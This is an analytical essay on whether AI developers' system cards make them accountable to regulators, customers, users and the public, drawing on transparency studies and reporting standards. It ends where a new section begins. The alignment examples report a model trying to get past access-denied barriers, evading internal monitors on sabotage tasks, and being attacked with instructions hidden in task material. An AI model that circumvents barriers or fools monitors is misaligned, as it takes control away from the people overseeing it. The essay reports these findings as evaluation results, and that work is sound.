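# Accountability for AI Developers' Self-Published Safety Evaluations: Regulators, Customers, Users and the Public

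## What is a system card, and what would it take to be accountable for one?

A system card is the report that an AI developer publishes with a new model, giving its own account of the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The developers discussed here are companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their safety evaluations test what dangerous things a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. California now requires a report of this kind for the most capable models, though developers had published system cards for years before that law.

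A recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI released with the model on 3 September. With the appendices OpenAI added over the following weeks, it runs to nearly 250,000 characters, or well over a hundred printed pages. It opens with a seven-point overview, which OpenAI also published separately that day as a *Safety overview* (2026). The first point is that Astra has reached the Critical level of cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Later chapters cover training data, OpenAI's internal use of the model, harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its refusals), health, factual errors and alignment (roughly, whether the model does what people intend).

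In one test from the alignment chapter, OpenAI put the model into professional work tasks just after it had met a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and counted how often it looked for a way round. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra did so in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that the test mostly covers low-stakes situations and that it ran without outer safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. The figures show a large improvement, but also that the company's best model still tried to get round a barrier in about one run out of five. OpenAI designed the test, ran it, chose the comparison and wrote the interpretation.

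### From two pages to a book

The system card began as the model card, a record of one to two pages that *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed for every released machine-learning model. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. In the paper's leading example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had to discover for herself that commercial face-recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. The model card was supposed to reveal such errors before release by reporting performance separately by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these. A person could then, at least in principle, look up how well the system worked on people like her.

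Mitchell and colleagues named seven kinds of reader, and investors were not among them. Six of the seven build or adapt models, build products on them, adopt them for an organisation or make policy about them. The seventh is the "impacted individual", who might use the card to understand the model or to pursue remedies. The template had lines for the developer's name, from which readers could infer possible conflicts of interest, and for where to send questions. Mitchell and colleagues did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that companies might be unable to describe their training data.

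The idea spread widely but unevenly. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses some 32,000 model cards and finds that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. Mitchell and colleagues had expected this kind of incentive to publish cards, since a card helps potential users choose a model. But *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, held more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025, and that over half had incomplete documentation.

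Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat credit Meta with the argument for moving from "model" to "system", which is that risk arises in the whole product, from the data through the model to everything around it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that Anthropic released under two names with different levels of safeguards. A description of the model alone would miss the difference between the two products.

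OpenAI used the newer name, "system card", for the report it published with GPT-4 in March 2023, which included findings from outside experts it had asked to probe the model. Today's long release reports follow that pattern. The names still overlap. Google says "model card", and the change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that "model card" was changed to "system card" on page 13. Meta's system cards are a different sort of document. Sidhpurwala and colleagues count 22 of them, mostly about how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see, and describe them as aimed at general users.

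The cards have changed in subject as well as length. Mitchell and colleagues cared most about whether a system worked equally well for different groups of people. Of the seven headline points in the Astra card, only the last concerns such a group, users under 18. The rest cover hacking, jailbreaks, misbehaviour by the model and how to monitor for it. That is a sensible response to what the models can now do, but it gives individuals less information they could apply to their own cases.

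The barrier test is a first-party evaluation, which the developer runs on its own model. In a third-party evaluation, an outside organisation runs the test, with or without the developer's cooperation. The Astra card also reports a third-party evaluation by Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks on AI systems. Working with OpenAI, Gray Swan tested Astra against 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads while doing a task. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although Gray Swan ran the test, OpenAI controls the card that reports the result.

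### Why publishing is only the first part

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, by which a company is already being accountable when it publishes its test results, including some bad ones. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but extending his definition to private companies seems fairly safe, because no part of it depends on the actor being a public body.

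The last stage is contested. Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens insists on the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is merely providing information. He doesn't require that sanctions actually be imposed, and he counts many things as consequences, including a fine, a lost career, the discomfort of explaining oneself on television, and even a reward. The forum also doesn't have to act alone. An ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave enforcement to parliament. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* restates the same sequence and quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen on what it requires of a forum, including standards for assessing the conduct and the capability to sanction it.

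The Astra card does well on explanation. OpenAI admits in its overview that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to do certain sabotage tasks. Bovens excludes propaganda from account-giving, and this passage is clearly not propaganda. But he also requires the explanation to be addressed to a specific forum, and the card is on a web page for anyone to read.

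The change log suggests that OpenAI was responding to somebody's questions. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the alignment chapter to make clear which tests it had built after training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It also removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion". OpenAI may simply have reread its own text, however, and the log doesn't show who asked any questions or whether OpenAI left others unanswered.

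On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The wrong figures had been in the card for 19 days. Anthropic also publishes corrections, including one of a tenth of a percentage point on a benchmark in the Opus 4.6 card. These correction logs count in the developers' favour, since a company that treated its card purely as advertising would have little reason to keep one. But publishing a card doesn't give readers a way to penalise OpenAI for the error or reward it for correcting it.

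Bovens concludes that transparency is a prerequisite for accountability but does not amount to it, because it "does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum". He also provides the best evidence for the opposite view. School inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands put their reports on individual schools online. Bovens found little sign that many parents complained or moved their children because of the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. More generally, people who expect a bad verdict often change their conduct before it arrives, so a developer that knows it must publish a number may work harder on it. This is a real benefit of self-publication, but it depends on the developer expecting that someone whose opinion matters to it will read the card and care about the results.

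### Upward and downward

Research on charities has terms for the different groups an organisation answers to. In the 1990s governments were paying for a growing share of the work of development charities, and Edwards and Hulme (1996), in *Too Close For Comfort?*, examined how this funding affected the charities. Government grants made up between 18% and 52% of the income of Britain's five largest development charities in 1994, up from between 7% and 15% ten years earlier. Edwards and Hulme distinguished "upwards" accountability, to trustees, donors and host governments, from "downwards" accountability, to partners, staff, supporters and the people the charity serves. No organisation can answer equally to all of these groups all the time, and Edwards and Hulme saw a danger that accountability would skew towards the most powerful.

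They described how this can happen. Donors ask for short-term, countable results, so charities produce those. Competition for contracts encourages charities to treat information as public relations, "releasing the good and hiding the bad". When a charity has many overseers, each may assume that another is looking closely, so the charity ends up explaining itself properly to none of them.

Edwards and Hulme themselves called the evidence inconclusive. They found no universal relationship between official money and weak accountability, and cited work suggesting that donors' demands can make reporting more accurate. Later research mostly supports the worry. In *Accountability in practice*, Ebrahim (2003) reviewed five mechanisms that charities use, from disclosure statements to social audits, and found the upward ones much more developed than the downward ones. In *How does accountability affect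 mission?*, a case study of a non-profit serving immigrants and refugees, Christensen and Ebrahim (2006) found that meeting donors' requirements did not necessarily help the organisation do its job. In *Have NGOs 'Made a Difference?'*, Edwards (2008) looked back over fifteen years and concluded that charities had not paid enough attention to the call for better accountability. By then, political opponents were using this weakness as cover for attacks on charities.

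AI developers, like charities, explain themselves most carefully to those who can withhold money or permission. But the comparison fails in at least one respect. Charities exist to serve their beneficiaries, so neglecting them is a failure by the charity's own standards. A company doesn't promise to serve everyone its product affects.

### The audiences, and four questions to ask of each

Several groups have a stake in whether a system card is right.

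- **Regulators** are public bodies with legal powers over the developer, and accountability to them runs upward.
- **Investors** have put money into the developer. Accountability to them runs upward as well, and they are the group that Mitchell and colleagues left out.
- **Business customers** pay for the model and build it into their own work. They are awkward to place, because the developer serves them and also needs their money. A large customer probably belongs with the investors, and a small one closer to the users.
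- **Users** are the people who put requests to the model, often for little or no money. Accountability to them runs downward.
- **Affected persons** are all those whom a system can harm or disadvantage, whether or not they use it. A job applicant may never learn that an employer's software ranked her. Accountability to her runs downward too, though the developer hardly "serves" her.

Civil society here means non-profits, consumer groups, universities, journalists and community organisations that are independent of developers and governments. These groups can ask questions and make judgements on behalf of people who lack the time or training to do so, much as Bovens's ombudsman does.

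Bovens uses "the problem of many eyes" to describe the difficulty an actor faces when different forums want different information and apply different criteria. An investor may want to know whether a safety problem will delay a product, while a parent wants to know what the product says to a fifteen-year-old. A developer that answers both with one long document also risks the problem Edwards and Hulme described, in which each reader assumes that a better-qualified reader has checked it.

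His definition turns into four questions that one can put to each audience in turn.

1. **What does it receive?** This includes anything the developer hands over privately, and whether the audience can understand what it gets.
2. **Can it question the developer?** An address for comments is a start, but the test is whether the developer has to answer.
3. **Can it judge?** To do this an audience needs a standard of its own and enough evidence to reach a verdict different from the developer's.
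4. **Can it impose a consequence?** Fines and lawsuits count, and so do cancelled contracts, bad publicity and a complaint to a body with the power to act.

Those who understand the tests in a system card may not be those who can penalize the developer. A business customer can cancel its contract without understanding any of the tests, while a university laboratory may understand them very well but have no contract to cancel.

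## Are system cards written for investors, customers and regulators rather than users?

Developers seldom say who a system card is for, so researchers have to infer the intended readers from evidence such as the card's stated purpose, its topics, how technical it is, when it is released, and what staff say in interviews. Staff know their employer's priorities at first hand, but researchers have interviewed very few of them. Topics are much easier to study because the cards are public, but they are also easy to over-interpret, since one test can matter to several audiences. For example, whether a chatbot encourages self-harm matters to parents and also to a company about to put the chatbot on its own website.

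The people a system card is written for, the people who read it and the people who benefit from the testing it reports can be different groups. A developer might write for the public and fail to reach it, or write for its customers and still run tests that protect everybody.

### Purpose and timing

Anthropic's recent system cards open by describing their contents and don't name an intended reader. The Claude Opus 4.8 card, from May 2026, says that it "reports results from a wide variety of pre-deployment evaluations". The Claude Opus 5 card, from July 2026, starts with the model's gains in coding, computer use and long office tasks, then turns to evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. The abstract of the Claude Opus 4.6 card mentions financial analysis and document creation before safety. These openings read a little like sales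 material, and a business choosing a model would want the information in them, but so would someone who pays for Claude to help with her own spreadsheets.

Meta has stated a clearer purpose. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He reports that Meta presents its safety report on the model Muse Spark as the evidence that informed its decision to launch. If so, the first readers were probably the people at Meta who made the decision, and the public later received a version of what they read. Samadi himself thinks such documents have to justify a release to many audiences, including regulators, journalists and future users.

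Meta, by contrast, said that its older system cards for Facebook and Instagram were for users. Green and Procope, writing for Meta in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*, said it was important to "educate our users about how our AI systems work". Since a developer can say when it is writing for users, the lack of a stated audience in later cards is weak evidence that users are no longer the main audience, though it hardly points to investors or regulators instead.

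The timing of a system card's publication helps only slightly in identifying its intended readers. Developers usually publish the card with the model, which suits anyone deciding whether to adopt it, whether a bank or a student. A regulator that wanted to prevent a release would need the information earlier. Investors would presumably want it around a funding round, and nothing suggests that developers time their cards for that. California's law now requires a report at release, so timing is also weaker evidence of a developer's intentions than when publication was voluntary.

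### Who knows about the cards

The best evidence on who reads system cards comes from *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The respondents were 250 users of generative AI, 56 people who work in or advise on AI policy, and 94 "builders", who develop AI or put it into products. Only 29% of users had heard of system cards or used them, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of the policy group. Users who knew of the cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, while builders rated it at 80.

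The share of the general public that has heard of system cards is probably below 29%. Smith and colleagues recruited users mainly through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and these people are likely to know more about software than average. People who have heard of system cards may also never have read one.

Smith and colleagues then asked how important 13 kinds of transparency were, and whether people could find them in an AI tool they used. Users, policymakers and builders all rated nearly everything as important. But on a 100-point scale, the gap between importance and perceived availability averaged 35 points for users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. Users especially wanted to see sources for an answer. For a health question, 44% of users chose "usage limits" as one of the three most useful features, compared with 12% for a low-stakes question.

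A system card written for these people would list near the top what the model should not be used for. It still couldn't give them most of what they asked for, because sources and confidence levels have to appear beside each answer, and a document published on launch day can't provide that.

Smith and colleagues attribute the pattern to builders' greater power over which kinds of transparency exist. They may be right, but their survey can't establish this, because builders would know more than users about almost any technical document, whoever it was written for. The builder category also combines developers' own peers with the business customers who build products on their models, so a high score among builders is compatible with cards written for either group.

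The evidence on policymakers is less favorable to the cards than the 68% figure suggests. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) argue that the usual technical wording obscures what policy readers need, and that missing safety details can hurt these readers more than the card's intended users. They suggest plainer descriptions that would be insufficient for a researcher but would let a policy reader ask sensible follow-up questions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, raises a similar concern about consumers in *AI System Disclosures*, comparing technical disclosures to dense privacy notices that heavily burden the people they are meant to inform.

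Developers could serve both kinds of reader. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that displays the same test results in two ways. Researchers get the technical details, while regulators and other non-specialists get a summary of what each test measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Where a researcher would see a technical warning about reproducibility, a non-specialist sees "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." OpenAI's separate seven-point overview of the Astra card is a modest step in this direction, but most of the card is so detailed that few regulators and hardly any users would read it through.

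### What developers report about effects on society

The choice of topics is better evidence of priorities than format, which can result from habit or from a lack of time to rewrite. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of that choice. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 were entirely the work of third parties, 17 came from developers writing about their own models, and 20 contained both kinds of result.

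Reuel and colleagues looked for seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic. A report got 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if a reader could properly understand what the developer had done.

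Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. In reports issued at release, companies and non-profits both averaged 0.56, and universities averaged 0.77. The table gives the release-time averages for four large developers, across all of each developer's models in the sample.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
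| Sensitive content | 1.29 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Unequal performance | 1.18 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Environmental costs | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 |
| Privacy | 0.47 | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| Financial costs | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.30 | 1.18 |

The contrast between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates the difference in diligence. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for each topic, and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper about bias will explain its bias tests in detail, whereas a developer's report has to cover everything from coding to bioweapons. The scores also measure how fully a developer describes a test, not how good the test was. Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons, so a developer could do a lot of safety work and still get a low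 score.

The changes over time are more informative because they compare each developer with its own past. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues describe similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Reporting of environmental costs fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. But the average score for bias reporting across all developers rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, although the later figure is based on only 11 models.

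Reuel and colleagues distinguish topics that are hard to measure from topics that developers have stopped reporting. Nobody has a reliable way to measure a model's effect on the people who labelled its data, so developers may have a legitimate reason for not reporting it. But some developers used to publish their models' environmental impact and then stopped, so difficulty is a poor excuse for leaving it out.

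The ten interviews, conducted in September 2025 with staff of for-profit and non-profit developers, suggest why. One interviewee at a company told Reuel and colleagues that social-impact tests tend to go ahead only when they help to win customers, change the business figures or are required by law. The same person said the company considered bias but downplayed it because of the political climate. Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies avoided reporting on it so as not to look bad. A third said that business customers concentrate on toxic output, which already has a place in corporate risk management, because they worry about their reputations. Bias and unequal performance are less closely connected to reputational risk. This fits the scores, in which sensitive content is the most consistently reported of the seven topics.

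These remarks are the closest thing available to direct evidence for the thesis, and they support part of it, since customers and regulators influence which social-impact tests get done. But ten anonymous interviewees can't represent an industry, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and unrepresentative. The interviewees were also explaining why companies run certain tests, which is a slightly different matter from who companies think will read the results. None of the quoted remarks mentions investors.

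### Do companies that sell to businesses disclose more?

If business customers are an important audience for system cards, companies that depend on them will probably disclose more than companies that sell to the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides data for a rough test. It awards each company up to 100 points for publishing information about itself and its main model. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

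Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports, and seven agreed. They compiled the information themselves for six others, including Anthropic. Two people independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. Final scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. Anthropic got 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

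The average score in 2025 was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), members of the Index team present this as a general fall in transparency, while noting that the criteria had changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies, which averaged 21.5 points. Without these companies, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

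Some of the decline is nevertheless real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses want to know about a model's training data and safeguards because they take on some of its risks when they build on it. IBM advertises its models on these grounds.

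Four companies is a small sample, however, and Amazon, with 39 points, scored below both Google and Anthropic. All four also wrote their own submissions, while only three of the other nine companies did, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. One company declined to take part because it thought this type of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses. The Index also counts everything a company has made public, from its terms of use to its energy consumption, so a high score doesn't mean a good system card.

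The Index team, writing for Stanford HAI, concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. This makes disclosure hard to explain by audience alone, since developers with similar customers and regulators can disclose very different amounts. The large American developers differ less, however, and Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a humiliating score but see little to gain from an excellent one.

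### What customers and investors can give or withhold

A large business customer has the most influence before it signs. It can send the developer a questionnaire about testing and security, and refuse to buy if the answers are poor. It can also ask for a contract in which the developer promises that its published results are accurate, or agrees to give notice of model changes or pay compensation if something goes wrong. A small customer usually has to accept the standard terms. All 13 companies in the Index publish their terms of use, and Wan and colleagues point out that these terms determine how liability passes between developer, business and user, and can help the developer defend itself in court.

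Insurers can also put pressure on developers, though less directly. If a business wants cover for harm that its AI product might cause, an insurer can ask for evidence of testing, charge more when the evidence is weak, or exclude AI from the policy. The business then has a reason to pass the insurer's questions on to the developer. Some of the answers may be in the published system card, though an insurer would care more about how the business itself uses the model.

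Government agencies are customers too, and must follow public rules when they use AI. Samadi compares the cards with one set of these rules, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office, but stresses that it sets no legal standard for private developers. It influences them indirectly, because an agency that must assess an AI system's risks will need documentation from its developer, and a developer that wants the contract has a reason to supply some.

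Investors can withhold capital, which developers need in enormous amounts. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might affect testing. In its account, funders look at benchmark scores, market adoption, media coverage and past incidents. They then fund the high scorers, which gives developers more reason to chase high scores. Dave and colleagues simulated this with six developers and 51 groups of customers, and they offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses. It is a plausible description of the incentives, but not evidence of what any actual investor reads.

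Investors can also sue. In the United States, a company that sells shares, listed or not, can be liable for misleading investors about something important. A developer therefore has good reason to make sure that its system card agrees with what it tells investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both unlisted when Wan and colleagues scored them. A company that offers shares to the public normally has to publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business. Comparing the prospectus with the company's system card would be a much better test of what it tells investors than the card alone.

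But liability can also make a developer say less. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Index published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores help sell a model, while an admitted risk may help an injured customer sue. If so, commercial readers give developers a reason to publish capability results but leave out risks.

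Another problem with the idea that developers write cards for their most powerful readers is that some of those readers can get information elsewhere. Someone about to invest a billion dollars can ask for internal documents, question the staff and perhaps negotiate a seat on the board. A very large customer can do some of this too. The readers who depend most on the published card are those without such access, including small businesses, journalists, outside researchers and interested users.

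### Other explanations for the same documents

Researchers may be writing the cards for other researchers. This would explain the technical language and the low awareness among users without assuming a financial motive, and it fits the builders' scores in Smith and colleagues' survey. Developers may also write some of the documentation for their own use. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) argues that documentation is useful for more than external accountability, and Meta's description of its Muse Spark report suggests that the report was first used to make an internal decision.

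Fellow researchers would want to repeat the tests, but developers rarely let them, which counts against this explanation. Only two of the 13 companies in the Index published the code and prompts needed to reproduce their capability evaluations, and only IBM did so for its risk evaluations. The people who write system cards may well have researchers in mind, but somebody else evidently has a say in what gets published.

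A second explanation is that the cards concentrate on catastrophic risks because these are the most serious. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon protects users and non-users alike, whether or not they read the results. This largely explains why tests for hacking and weapons have displaced the fairness tests that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. It doesn't explain why developers stopped reporting their energy use, since they could include a page of environmental figures without cutting anything from the chapter on bioweapons.

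Some cards also cover subjects that directly concern users. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card lists "user wellbeing evaluations" among its safety tests. Samadi notes that Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers child safety, and Wan and colleagues mention an addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 card on sensitive conversations. The Astra card has a headline point about users under 18. These examples rule out the strongest version of the thesis, that users' interests play no part. But they don't show that users are the intended readers, because regulators, business customers and the developer's lawyers also worry about children and mental health.

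### How much can content reveal about intent?

When several audiences want the same information, its inclusion in a system card is almost no evidence of which audience the developer had in mind. Cases where the audiences want different information are more useful to examine.

Environmental impact is one such case. It matters to people who live near a data centre and to the wider public, but less to someone choosing a coding assistant. Developers could report it, and some did, but most have stopped. The commercial explanation fits this case well, and the interviews support it.

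What developers disclose about training data fits less well with the idea that system cards are written for customers. Business customers have good reason to want this information, and IBM uses its openness about training data to attract them. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all sell to businesses, disclose little. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits as a likely reason. If these developers were writing mainly for their customers, they would presumably disclose more.

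Both cases fit a simpler explanation, that developers publish what helps them and withhold what could hurt them, and that business customers and regulators have more influence than users over what helps or hurts. There is reasonable evidence that business customers and regulators have this influence, at least for social impacts. There is very little evidence that developers write system cards for investors. Supporting that claim would require evidence from inside the companies, such as drafting instructions or records of who asked for changes before publication.

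## Can an outside reader check what a system card claims?

A system card is more useful if other people can check it, whoever its intended readers are. A reader with some expertise can partly check a card by asking whether the developer's conclusion follows from the test, if the card describes the test fully. Running the test again is a stronger check, but it requires the test questions and access to the same model.

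### What a result has to come with

A reader who wants to check a result needs to know at least the following.

- Which version of the model the developer tested, and with which safeguards. A model that refuses a dangerous question may still know the answer, so a low score with safeguards on is weak evidence about what someone could get out of it with a jailbreak.
- What the tasks were, with at least one example.
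- The prompts and settings, including which tools the model had and how long it could work.
- How many attempts the model got at each task, and whether the score is its average or its best.
- The scoring rule, and who or what did the grading.
- How well people do on the same test, and which people.
- How much the score might vary by chance.
- What score would have worried the developer, and whether it decided this before seeing the result.

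A simple calculation shows why these details matter. Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards blocked all 300 harmful requests in a test. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of a perfect run is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1% (a 95% upper bound), but can't claim that it is zero. At a rate of 1%, a service that received 100,000 such requests would let about 1,000 through. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests with no failures.

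Even the 1% figure depends on details that a reader may not have. If the 300 requests were 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the wording made no difference, the developer has only 30 independent tests and the bound rises to about 9.5%. If the grader missed half of all failures, the bound for 300 independent requests doubles to 2%. The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test, which didn't measure what someone could find by spending a week looking for an unusual request that works.

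The number of attempts can change a reader's impression just as much. Gray Swan's 8.5% for Astra, for example, was the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that would be about 0.6% per attempt. This conversion is rough because real scenarios differ in difficulty, but a reader who saw "0.6%" without the number of attempts would probably feel much safer than one who saw "8.5%".

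### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned requirements like these into a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 items in six groups, which cover the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how the testers got the model to perform, the model's scores, human scores, and the developer's interpretation of the results. A report gets one point for each item it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

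Some of the items are demanding. If another AI model did the grading, the developer should name it and state how closely it agrees with human experts, since automated graders tend to favour models from their own family. The information also has to be in the report itself. A report that leaves out human scores fails that item, even if the benchmark's designers published them elsewhere.

McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a threshold. Before testing, a developer states that a score below 60%, the level of people with an undergraduate science degree, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score wouldn't prove that the model was dangerous, but it would require further testing. A reader who knows this in advance can tell what a score of 55% or 75% means without relying on the developer's interpretation.

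STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for describing a poor test perfectly, although readers could then see that it was poor. The first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It leaves out experiments that measure how much a model helps human volunteers, and exercises in which experts probe a model freely.

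In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards for being among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, and they gave each company a chance to dispute their assessment.

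Together, the three cards at least partly satisfied 16 of 23 items, but individual tests satisfied far fewer. The best-reported o3 test at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items, the best for Opus 4 satisfied 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini satisfied 5 of 19. Since at least one developer published something on most of the items, the others probably could have too.

### One result, item by item

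OpenAI reported in its April 2025 system card for o3 that the model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as OpenAI's earlier model o1. The test asks a model to find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, later ran its own version of the test on o3, and comparing the two results shows what a reader of the card would have missed.

| What a reader needs | What OpenAI's card provided |
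|---|---|
| Model version | A warning that scores for live models such as o1 came from their latest versions, and might differ slightly from scores at launch |
| Tasks | The name of the test, but no example question; OpenAI used an early question set that differed slightly from the final one |
| Prompts, settings and attempts | No full account |
| Scoring rule | Yes: multiple choice, with one answer to select |
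| Human baseline | Yes |
| Uncertainty | No confidence interval |
| Threshold set beforehand | No public statement of what result would have changed the conclusion |

The scoring rule mattered most. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to select every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have hit a ceiling, which would have concealed o3's improvement. A reader of the card could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

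The example is poor evidence that OpenAI was hiding anything. SecureBio published its recommended method after the card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have warned readers that it was departing from that method. When OpenAI changed another test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions, it explained the change clearly. The example does show that a developer can state the scoring rule correctly in a card and still leave most readers with the wrong idea, since few of them would know that a harder format gives a different result.

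The missing human baseline in Google's card had a larger effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models and found moderate improvements on six tests. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, which is much more alarming than a moderate improvement over other Gemini models. The comparison with experts is imperfect because the human virology scores came from the harder format.

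In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving a sample question. A reader can't tell whether answering them required textbook facts or a workable plan.

These cards are well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. For example, OpenAI stated the reasoning setting and the absence of outer safeguards for the barrier test in the Astra card.

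None of the three 2025 cards included an explanation of what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion. This explanation is probably the hardest item to supply, because developers judge risk from many tests together and may have good reason not to commit to a numerical threshold. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk. The developer could revise the set later.

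Other industries deal with the problem by writing a safety case, a structured argument that links each piece of evidence to a claim about safety. This gives an outsider something more definite to challenge than a list of scores, but checking it is slow. For *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case*, six people each spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, reviewing a safety case published by Google DeepMind. The company clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers had little contact with it. Few readers of a system card could spend that much time on it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

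### How often the basic details are missing

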